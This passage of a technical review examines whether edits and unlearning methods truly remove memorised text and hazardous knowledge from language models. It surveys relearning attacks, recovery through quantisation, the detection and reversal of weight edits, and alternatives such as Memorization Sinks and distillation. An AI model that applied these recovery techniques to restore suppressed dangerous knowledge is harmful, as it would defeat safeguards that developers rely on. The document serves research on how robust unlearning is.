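The same paper suggests that a model may need more training after an SVD edit to regain its full range of expression, and this training could bring back suppressed passages even if nobody is trying to recover them. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it on whatever they like. Several groups have measured relearning after other kinds of edit, but we can only infer what their results imply for truncation.

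### Three ways to retrain an edited model

The most direct test is to train the edited model on the suppressed passage. The passage may need very little training to return. In the earlier example of random sampling, greedy decoding failed at only one token, where the correct token had a probability of 0.4 and a rival had 0.6. Raising the correct token's score by 0.41 relative to the rival's would make the two equally likely, and raising it slightly more would restore the whole passage. A model that had never seen the passage would have to learn dozens of tokens, so the test needs such a model for comparison.

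Without a second OLMo-2 to compare with, researchers could train the edited model on passages written after its training data ended, and check whether it relearns the suppressed passages faster than it learns the new ones. If it starts out predicting the suppressed passages better, it has a head start already visible in its output probabilities. If researchers choose new passages that start with the same loss and the model still learns the suppressed ones faster, the weights hold something that the probabilities didn't show.

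Researchers could also split the 500 suppressed Dolma validation passages in half, train the edited OLMo-2 on one half and test whether it starts reciting the other. Training on a page of Swedish addresses can't teach a model the wording of an Emily Dickinson poem, so if a long passage from the other half came back, some trace of it must have remained in the weights after the edit. The researchers would have to check that the halves don't overlap and leave out lists and number sequences.

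Training on ordinary text unrelated to the passages tests whether routine fine-tuning would undo the edit by accident. A passage that stays suppressed in this test may still return quickly in one of the others.

### Recovery in a four-layer model

Rupa and Andy ran both the direct test and the test with unrelated text on their small character-level transformer. They edited different parts of the model to stop it producing a secret, then trained it on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 0.90. The value matrix in the table is the part of an attention head that determines what information the head passes on.

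| Part edited | Training steps until recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

The first row makes no sense as it stands. The unedited model already gives the secret a probability of almost 1, which is above the threshold, so it should need no training steps. The paper doesn't explain the reported step count. It may refer to a different starting point, but until someone clarifies this, the row can't serve as a baseline.

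An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that the edited model needed five times as many steps as the original to recover the secret, and described this as resistance to relearning. The revised version says that none of the edits provides any resistance. Both versions compare the edited model with the original, which had already learned the secret, when the useful comparison is with a model that had never seen it.

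The direct test doesn't include a model that never memorised the secret. Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step can't have been removed. This is plausible, because ordinary learning rarely takes a string from near zero to over 90% so quickly, but the speed also depends on the step size and the length of the secret. The teacher from their distillation experiment would have made a good control because it had no fixed text to memorise.

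For the indirect test, Rupa and Andy compared the edited model with the unedited model and with a control that started from random weights. They trained all three on background text that never contained the secret. The unedited model gave the secret a probability of 0.99998 after the first step. The edited model stayed below 0.0026 for all fifty steps, and the control stayed below 0.016. The background text therefore didn't bring the secret back, and the edited model came no closer to the threshold than a network that had never learned the secret.

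Fifty steps is a short test and, as with the probes, results from this small model may not carry over to text that a large model memorised in pretraining. But the two tests show that an edit can survive training on one kind of text and fail almost immediately when the model is trained on another.

### Retraining on other facts

Unlearning seems to be more fragile in larger models. Rupa and Andy cite a study by Hu and colleagues in which a small amount of harmless fine-tuning restored most of what the models were supposed to forget. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study, among others, for a slightly different claim, that training on a small part of the forgotten material can restore the rest. For a developer, the first description means that a customer could undo an edit by accident, while the second requires someone to have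 some of the forgotten material.

Xiao and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Deeb and Roger that checks whether retraining a model on some of the facts it was made to forget also brings back the others. The tester splits the facts into two sets that reveal as little as possible about each other, applies the unlearning method to both, then retrains the model on one set and measures its accuracy on the other. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

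This is good evidence that the methods had mostly hidden the facts. However, some of the recovery could have come from repairing more general damage. If unlearning made a model worse at answering any question about biology, training it on some biology questions could improve its answers to the rest. Exact recitation of a long passage would be a cleaner measure, because general competence in a subject isn't enough to reproduce 48 particular tokens in order.

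### Why some changes reverse faster than others

The earlier example of averaged curvature helps explain these results. It compared the weight directions used for grammar, a rare passage and a widely copied lyric. Suppose an edit moves the weights away from their trained values along each of these directions, and later training moves them back. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining gap along a direction by 1 − 0.1 × the curvature in that direction.

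| What the direction holds | Average curvature | Gap left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lyric with 50 copies | 5 | 0.1% |
| Grammar | 1 | 35% |
| Passage with one copy | 0.1 | 90% |
| The same passage, if the training text leaves it out | 0 | 100% |

After ten steps, the lyric's direction has almost completely recovered, while the rare passage's has barely moved. If the training text doesn't contain the rare passage, training doesn't restore its direction, because no other text in this simplified example uses that direction.

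Training on the rare passage alone is different because the curvature is then 100. A learning rate of 0.1 would overshoot badly, but a rate of 0.005 would halve the gap at every step, leaving 0.1% of it after ten steps, and a rate of 0.01 would close it in one. The same edit can therefore be very durable against ordinary training but useless against someone who has the passage, which is the pattern Rupa and Andy found in their small model.

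Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument about activations. They computed the principal components of the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward blocks on text to be forgotten. These are the directions along which the activations vary most, and a few of them accounted for most of the variation. They then compared the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. For each component, they calculated a recovery ratio, which is the share of the change from unlearning that retraining reversed.

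Gradient ascent changed the dominant components most, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in them. The minor components changed less and recovered less. According to their theory, the recovery ratio after T steps of retraining is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the component and c is a constant. This has the same form as the toy case, with variance in place of curvature, since multiplying a gap by slightly less than one at every step makes it shrink exponentially.

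The formula relies on strong approximations. It assumes that the network's activations respond linearly to small weight changes, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide networks, and that the retraining text varies along the same main directions as the forgotten text.

They also argue that minor components should recover slowly because texts on the same topic share little of the variance in these components. Let ρ be the shared fraction of a component's variance. When training averages the gradient over B texts, the ratio of shared signal to noise is roughly the square root of Bρ/(1 − ρ). With 16 texts, this ratio is 12 if ρ is 0.9 but only 0.4 if ρ is 0.01. A larger batch would raise the ratio, but training would still recover only what related texts share. The argument does not apply to training on the forgotten passage itself, which supplies the missing details directly.

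### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues used these findings to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which aims to make unlearning last by changing the dominant components less. Before calculating the unlearning loss, MCU subtracts the average direction of the activations and their largest principal components, so the loss mostly rewards changes to the minor components.

MCU is added to other methods. One of them, MLP Breaking, trains the feed-forward blocks so that their outputs on the forgotten material no longer resemble the originals. Another, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes common directions from the gradients during unlearning. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions after unlearning and after retraining on the other 80% of the material. The cyber and biology questions test potentially dangerous knowledge, and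 Years tests knowledge of the dates of 20th-century events.

| Method | Cyber | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

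Without CIR or MCU, retraining restored almost all of the model's accuracy on the cyber questions. MCU alone did very little to prevent this. CIR prevented much more of the recovery, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy after retraining by another 3 to 9 percentage points. Guessing would score 25% on the cyber and biology questions, so the combination left little recovery to measure, especially in biology. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to about 64.5%.

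Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which makes MCU look better than the final accuracy does. On the cyber questions, adding MCU to CIR shrank this gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of the reduction came from lower accuracy after retraining, and the rest came from higher accuracy before it, because the model with CIR alone had started at 20.2%, below chance.

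Further comparisons also suggest that the choice of directions matters. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy on the cyber questions after retraining was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. Subtracting 32 less dominant directions gave 36.9%. But the results can be erratic. On the biology questions, subtracting two dominant directions gave 36.7% accuracy after retraining, worse than leaving MCU out, while subtracting four gave 24.3%.

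These experiments tested question answering, not recitation. They are relevant to SVD edits mainly because they test the general idea that changes along rarely used directions last longer.

### What this predicts for SVD and K-FAC edits

The principal components in MCU describe the activations, while the singular components that an SVD edit deletes describe a weight matrix. A singular component can therefore be small even if the activations vary a lot along its input direction.

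The singular values of a weight matrix aren't enough to predict how quickly further training would rebuild a deleted component, because the speed also depends on the inputs. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2, and truncation deletes its response to the direction (1, −1). If most inputs lie close to that direction, ordinary text relies heavily on the deleted component, and further training on ordinary text would soon rebuild it. If most inputs lie close to (1, 1), the model rarely uses the deleted component and would rebuild it slowly.

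By inference, a K-FAC edit should last fairly well when someone trains the model on other text, because it removes the directions with low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues expect it to last less well. An SVD edit should give more mixed results. Some of the smallest components that Staats and colleagues examined in other language models line up with the main activation directions, and these would return early, while components that act on rarely used directions would return late.

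If recitation depends mainly on the rarely used directions, a developer could repair an SVD-edited model by training it briefly on clean text. Perplexity would fall back towards its original level before much of the memorised text returned. The developer could test this by measuring perplexity and recitation at intervals during the repair, and stopping early could preserve most of the suppression. If recitation returned as fast as perplexity improved, the edit would have done little more than damage the model temporarily.

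The optimistic version is open to doubt. The theory describes how fast training restores the deleted directions, but a model could recite the passage again without restoring them. The edit to OLMo-2 7B leaves 31 of the 32 feed-forward blocks and all the attention heads unchanged, and any of these could learn to compensate. If the model gets only one or two tokens of a passage wrong, a slight change elsewhere might be enough to bring the passage back.

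Heavily repeated text is another likely exception. In the toy case, the lyric with 50 copies recovers almost immediately if the new training text contains copies in the same proportion. Some lyrics and speeches are widely copied on the web, so a developer who repaired a model with ordinary web text could teach it the same passages again. Filtering the repair data would prevent this only for passages the developer had thought to look for.

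The low rank of the truncated matrix doesn't prevent relearning either. A gradient step adds a multiple of δxᵀ to the matrix, and x usually points partly along the deleted input directions, so the first few steps start to fill them in again. The rank stays low only if the developer stores the matrix as two thinner matrices and trains those, as some compression methods do. Even then, training can change the rest of the model.

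The type of repair also affects whether the text comes back. A repair like Sinha and Fleuret's trains each layer of the edited model to match the original model's output. If the sample text contained memorised passages, this would probably restore some of the responses that the edit was meant to delete. Ordinary next-token training on clean text doesn't use the original model as a target.

### Rounding the weights

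Some edits can be undone without any training. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. According to Rupa and Andy's summary of *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation alone partly restored the forgotten outputs of unlearned models.

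Quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a set of allowed values, can bring the text back when unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.28. Both round to 0.3, so the quantised weight is the same with or without unlearning. If this happens to enough weights, the quantised model can behave much like a quantised version of the original.

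The cut to OLMo-2's gate projection is probably too large for 4-bit rounding to undo. In a random matrix of the same shape, the smaller half of the singular components holds about a quarter of the energy, so deleting that half would change the weights by about half their typical size (the square root of a quarter). With 4-bit storage, which allows 16 values, neighbouring values might be a little less than half a typical weight apart, so most of the edited weights would round to different values from the originals.

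This estimate is rough. A trained gate is not a random matrix and may have less energy in its small components. The calculation also ignores the fact that quantisation disturbs every other matrix in the model, which could help or hinder recitation. Many people run open models in quantised form, so a developer should repeat the extraction tests on the quantised versions.

### What the edited weights reveal

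Anyone with the edited weights can detect the truncation. Trained weight matrices generally have close to full rank, but the edited gate in OLMo-2 7B has 2,048 singular values of zero. Saving the matrix in a low-precision format turns these into very small numbers, which would still be easy to tell from the rest. An SVD of every matrix in the model would show which ones the developer had truncated and how many components were missing. Merullo and colleagues report that matrices edited with K-FAC keep full rank, so that edit is harder to spot this way.

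The truncated gate matrix can also be used to identify the inputs it no longer responds to. Its input space has 4,096 dimensions, and a 2,048-dimensional subspace, exactly the one spanned by the deleted input directions, now produces no output. An attacker could use this to concentrate retraining on the damaged part of the matrix, although the gate's original response to those inputs can't be recovered from the matrix itself.

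Edits that replace facts can leave much more behind. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied ROME and similar methods, which change a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix. The added matrix has to be strong to make the model give the new answer, so it often ends up among the largest singular components of the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the matrix ROME had added, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

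Youssef and colleagues therefore tried to reverse the edits by deleting the largest singular components, whereas normal truncation deletes the smallest. They removed up to 15 components and needed neither the original weights nor any information about the edited fact. The table shows how often the next token then matched the original model's, over 310 separate ROME edits.

| Model | Match after removing the largest component | Best match | Components removed for best match | New answer still given |
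|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 10 | 27.4% |

The method works best in GPT2-XL, where a single component holds nearly the whole edit. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several components, and removing one has little effect. The new answer disappears more reliably than the original one returns. In GPT-J, the best setting leaves the new answer in only 2.3% of cases, but in nearly 18% the model gives neither answer.

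Youssef and colleagues could also work out what an edit had inserted. They trained another part of the model on 600 edited matrices to name the new answer from only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. On edits it hadn't seen, this decoder named the right answer in 88% to over 99% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method. It did nearly as well on kinds of fact that were missing from its training data.

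These methods work because the edit added something to the matrix and left the old contents largely in place. A truncated matrix is W − D, where D is the sum of the deleted components, and deleting more components can't bring D back. Even an attacker who worked out which inputs the gate in OLMo-2 no longer responds to would still be missing about 18 million independent numbers that described its response to them. OLMo-2's original weights are public, so an attacker could use those instead. If a developer released only the truncated version of a model, an attacker would have to recover the text from the model's other weights or by further training.

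## Do other methods remove more than an SVD edit?

Nobody seems to have shown that any method completely removes memorised text from a large language model that has already been trained. Some alternatives suppress recitation with less damage than an SVD edit appears to cause, at least by the measures their developers chose. Two approaches go further than editing. One uses the original training to prepare for later deletion, and the other trains a new model to imitate an edited one.

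The recitation scores can't be ranked because the studies used different models, passages and definitions of a match. It is easier to compare what each method needs in advance and how its developers tried to recover the text.

| Method | Needed in advance | Attempts at recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SVD edit | Some memorised passages, to choose the settings | Prompts that start or end elsewhere |
| Output vector editing | Every passage to be suppressed | Beam search and random sampling |
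| Pruning of attention heads | Ordinary text | None |
| Deletion of traced weights | The passages, training checkpoints and training data | None |
| Lower numerical precision | Nothing | None |
| Memorization Sinks | A list of repeated documents, before training | None |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Examples of what to forget, and a large body of text | Relearning, but of abilities rather than passages |

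### Rewriting what a few neurons add

A feed-forward block adds the sum of aᵢvᵢ over its hidden units to the residual stream, where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and vᵢ is its output vector. Hakimi and colleagues' output vector editing changes vᵢ so that the unit stops promoting a memorised token, and leaves aᵢ alone. Switching the unit off would also remove whatever it contributes to other text.

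The method picks a token in the suffix and finds up to five layers that strongly promote it, with up to five units in each. It then gives those units new vectors, which would ideally lower that token's score and leave all other scores unchanged. This is impossible in the first-generation OLMo-7B, because each vector has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The method therefore uses the closest least-squares approximation.

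The method targets a contribution 20 times as large as the original and opposite in sign, but achieves only a fraction c of that change, where c depends on the token. This leaves 1 − 21c times the original contribution. If c is 0.2, a contribution of 1 becomes −3.2, but if c is 0.02, it only falls to 0.58. The stronger version of the method therefore searches the suffix for tokens where a small weight change should achieve the most suppression.

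Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced at least approximately, with suffixes of 20 tokens. After up to five vector updates per passage, greedy decoding still produced a close match for 14.5% of them. When they generated 21 outputs per passage, using beam search and random sampling as well, the figure rose to 24.5%. REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors, did slightly better under greedy decoding (12.6%) but clearly worse in the broader test (32.0%). The SVD edit has been tested only with greedy decoding, so its scores could also understate how much memorised text remains.

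Allowing 20 updates per passage reduced the broader figure to 2.1%, but did more damage to other uses of the same words. Hakimi and colleagues collected ordinary sentences in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the targeted tokens. The edited model got 19% of these predictions wrong after five updates and 53% after 20. Accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point in both cases, so broad tests can miss damage concentrated on a few words.

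These results also come from 634 separately edited models, because the researchers restored the original weights before each new passage. When they applied 100 five-update edits to the same model, only 3.7% of the passages remained recoverable on average, but the damage varied widely with the order of the edits. Perplexity rose from 16.6 to 18.1 in the best of three runs and to 124.2 in the worst. After 50 edits, it had risen by only 1.3 on average. The method therefore seems better suited to a short list of known passages than to broad suppression.

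It also transferred poorly. In OLMo-1B, five updates left 90% of the passages recoverable, compared with 36% for REVS. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58% and 14%, although REVS more than doubled that model's perplexity on ordinary text.

### Switching off attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro choose which attention heads to delete without needing any memorised passages. They train on/off switches for the heads, using an objective that rewards switching heads off but penalises any increase in loss on ordinary text over the original model.

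Two other models gave results similar to the 86% drop in recitation in Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 XL, turning off 729 of 1,200 heads cut recited 32-token suffixes from 5,540 to 473, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.08 to 9.16. In Pythia-6.9B, turning off 374 of 1,024 heads cut recited suffixes from 20,000 to 3,500, and perplexity fell from 6.90 to 6.73.

The switches were trained for one kind of text, so these improvements don't show that general ability survived. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also trained switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they could turn off only 249 heads in Pythia-2.8B, and 6,995 of the 20,000 sequences remained memorised. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 74.9% to 75.4%. They did not test factual recall or arithmetic, which declined most after the K-FAC edit to OLMo-2.

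Turning off 249 random heads left 7,326 sequences, almost as few, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell to 36.2%. With longer prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens, random deletion stopped slightly more recitation in Pythia-2.8B than the switches trained on Wikipedia text. Almost any large deletion would therefore have stopped most of the recitation, and careful selection mattered mainly for preserving the model's abilities.

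The pruned model's confidence also suggests that some memorisation remained. In the unedited Pythia-2.8B, the best token after a memorised prefix scored 8.79 higher on average than the second-best (odds of about 6,600 to 1). Pruning reduced this gap to 3.60 (about 37 to 1), but after other prefixes the pruned model's gap was only 1.86 (about 6 to 1). The larger gap after memorised prefixes could be a trace of memorisation, but that text may also be easier to predict even for a model that hasn't memorised it.

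Pruning leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can turn the pruned attention heads back on. A developer could release the model without those heads' weights, but the feed-forward blocks would still be intact.

### Deleting weights traced through training

*Don't Forget!*, the study of how Pythia memorises, also includes an edit that sets a tiny fraction of the model's weights to zero. To choose the weights, the researchers took saved checkpoints from Pythia's training, simulated an update on each memorised passage, and calculated how much each weight's change lowered the loss on that passage. For example, if the update subtracts 0.01 from a weight and the loss rises by 2 per unit of that weight, the change lowers the loss by 0.02. They added up each weight's reductions over the checkpoints and chose the weights with the highest totals.

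In Pythia-1B, deleting 0.02% of the weights outside the embeddings, chosen using scores from early in training, stopped nearly all recitation of the 64 test passages. With scores from later checkpoints, deleting 0.002% was enough, or fewer than 20,000 weights. The smaller deletions raised the average loss on passages the model had not memorised by less than 0.1, which is a rise of at most about 10% in perplexity.

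This shows that recitation can depend on very few weights, but the researchers tested the edit on the same 64 passages they used to choose the weights. The edit might work only on those passages, just as BSN seems to work mainly on text like its training examples. The method also requires checkpoints and training data that most developers don't publish.

Setting a single attention head in the first layer of Pythia-1B to zero seems to have a broader effect, leaving only six of the 64 passages intact. However, it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. The researchers found no such head in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

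The successful edits change very different parts of the models. Most of the traced weights were in attention layers, while about 90% of Hakimi and colleagues' five-update edits were in the last eight feed-forward blocks. The SVD edit to OLMo-2 7B changes one block about two-thirds of the way through the model. Recitation seems easy to interrupt at many points, so the location of a successful edit is weak evidence of where the text is stored.

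### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation can bring back text that a model was made to forget, but it can also suppress memorised text. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured this suppression in three Pythia models, using 32-token prefixes and suffixes from the published lists of text each model had memorised. The table compares NF4, a common 4-bit format, with the highest precision tested. Perplexity is measured on text from the Pile.

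| Model | Recitation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 75.6% → 29.4% | 12.27 → 17.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 83.4% → 22.8% | 8.88 → 15.35 |
| Pythia-1B | 83.0% → 59.6% | 7.58 → 7.90 |

Quantising to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits, the 1B model still recited 72% of the passages it had recited before, while its perplexity rose by only 4%. With two other 4-bit formats, it recited 55% and 60% of them, and its perplexity rose by about 10%. Sasi concludes that compression is not a privacy defence.

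Sasi also concludes that recitation falls faster than ability. The paper measures this by dividing the logarithm of the share of recitation that survives by the logarithm of the original perplexity over the new one, which gives 8 for the 1B model in NF4. But this compares success over 32 tokens with an average per token. If errors were independent, losing about 1% of accuracy per token would reduce exact recitation to 72%. The measure would therefore often exceed 1 even if rounding affected memorised and ordinary text equally.

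The evidence of real forgetting is better for the 410M model, whose average run of correct tokens at the start of the suffix fell from about 28 to 12. But that model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Sasi suggests that more recitation survives in larger models, but the shares were 39%, 27% and 72% from the smallest model to the largest, so the trend depends entirely on the 1B model. Even before any loss of precision, the models failed to recite about a fifth of the passages on the published lists. *Don't Forget!* found a similar shortfall of 10–20% and attributed it to small numerical differences between computers. If so, some passages are so close to failing the exact test that almost any disturbance could make them count as suppressed.

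### The argument that later edits must do damage

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that editing a finished model is the wrong way to remove memorised natural text. Such text resembles everything else the model learns, so training reuses the model's general features to memorise it. Any edit that removes the memorised text would also disturb the model's general ability.

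Researchers trained a language model with 344 million parameters on short children's stories, 100 of which it saw 128 times each. In a second dataset, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off. One method worked well on the random strings but not on the natural stories, and both damaged the model more when the text was natural.

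They also prove that a two-layer linear network that learns many examples once and a single example repeatedly can't end training with the repeated example stored entirely in a direction no other example uses. The network could memorise the example that way or spread it across the general directions, but training in this kind of network ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared singular values. Suppose memorisation requires a total change of 1 in the singular values. Adding it all to one new singular value adds 1 to the sum of squares, while spreading it evenly over ten that start near zero adds only about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

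The proof needs several assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), from a special starting point.
- The general solution uses only the general directions, has a rank above two and has small singular values.
- The change needed to memorise the example is large enough, and at right angles to the general solution's outputs.
- Both the separate and the spread-out solution can fit all the training data perfectly.

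The last condition matters because, if the ordinary examples completely determined how the network responds to the general directions, the network could not reuse those directions for the repeated example without making errors elsewhere. Real language models also differ from the theorem's setting, since they have nonlinear layers, a different loss and a different optimiser. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem rules out only complete separation and does not determine how much damage a later edit must do.

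The OLMo-2 results therefore don't contradict the theorem. Merullo and colleagues say memorisation can be "disentangled in the weights", but their SVD and K-FAC edits both raised perplexity by nearly a fifth, and the K-FAC edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall. This damage would be expected if memorisation were partially entangled with the model's other abilities. Their tests also measured suppression, whereas Ghosal and colleagues are concerned with recovering the model that would have existed without the memorised text.

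The results are evidence against the stronger claim that natural text is too entangled for any later edit to suppress most of it without ruining the model. The edits suppressed most of the historical quotes, which are natural prose. They also suppressed Dolma passages, though some of these, such as HTML tags and rows of numbers, may be closer to the random strings than to the stories.

Reducing memorisation doesn't always lower general ability. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that self-training, in which a model learns from text it has generated, roughly halved verbatim extraction of code from Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B while their measured abilities improved. This shows that a developer can reduce both recitation and error in a finished model. It is not a clean test of whether memorisation and general ability were entangled, because self-training can change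 all the weights and build new abilities as it weakens old memories.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to force memorisation into a separate group of neurons. Repeated documents could update only those neurons, and all other documents updated the rest. The model learned more slowly because most of it could no longer learn from the repeated documents. Deleting the separate neurons also harmed the model, since the rest of the network had adapted to them.

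The Memorization Sinks method lets every document update most of the model. In the small experiment, 70% of the hidden units in each feed-forward block were active for all documents, and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each document had an identifier that activated the same 30% of the pool each time the document appeared. After training, the researchers deleted the whole pool.

The method relies on forgetting in the shared units. Each time the model trains on a repeated story, both the shared units and the story's sinks learn some of its wording. Updates from other documents then partly erase that wording from the shared units, but disturb the sinks less often because each sink is active for fewer documents. General patterns remain in the shared units because many documents reinforce them. The rest of the network also learns to work without any particular sink.

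Deleting the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorised them. Loss on new stories was about the same as after standard training. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text. After standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, again without harming prediction of new text.

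The remaining gap means the method did not fully remove the stories. Suppose that after deletion the loss per token is 2 on unseen stories and 1 on repeated ones. The model would then give the correct tokens average probabilities of about 14% and 37%, respectively. At 37% per token, it would almost never recite a long passage, but it would still hold information about the repeated stories.

Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than whether the model recited the text. They left adversarial extraction to future work and did not test relearning. The method can't fix an existing model, and repeated documents must be identified before training. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had inconsistent identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. This could be a problem for web pages that copy the same lyric with different text around it.

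### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use distillation to make unlearning harder to reverse. They apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then train a student model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model's output.

Their first experiment shows why the starting weights matter. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model until the outputs matched almost perfectly. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. When they trained both students on Korean, the first learned it quickly, while the second learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The first student's weights had kept much of what it needed for Korean, even though its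 output didn't show it. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

The advantage largely remained when the teacher was an unlearned model instead of one trained on filtered data. Some fresh students resisted relearning almost as well as models never trained on the unwanted material. The result depended on the teacher, and was weaker for arithmetic when unlearning had left the teacher with more of the unwanted ability.

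Training a fresh student costs far more than truncating a few matrices. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a variant called UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α makes relearning harder but requires more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

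UNDO did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a model that Google had already trained. It made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one commenter called the UNDO results underwhelming and argued that distilling an unlearned model is much like using it to filter harmful text out of the training data, which a separate classifier might do with less compute.

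None of these experiments involved memorised passages, which could leak through the teacher's probabilities. If an SVD edit lowers a memorised token from first place to second, the teacher no longer outputs the passage, but a student trained to match its full probabilities on that passage would learn to rank the token second too. A developer could leave known passages out of the distillation text, but not passages that nobody has identified. The leak is an inference, since nobody seems to have distilled an SVD-edited model and tested the student for memorised text.

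Rupa and Andy could still detect a trace after distillation from a clean teacher, which is another reason not to treat distillation as complete removal. But their student started from the model that had memorised the secrets, like Lee and colleagues' student that quickly relearned Korean. The result shows that matching a clean model's output is not enough, but not that a trace would appear in a student with random starting weights, which would have to learn it from the teacher's output.
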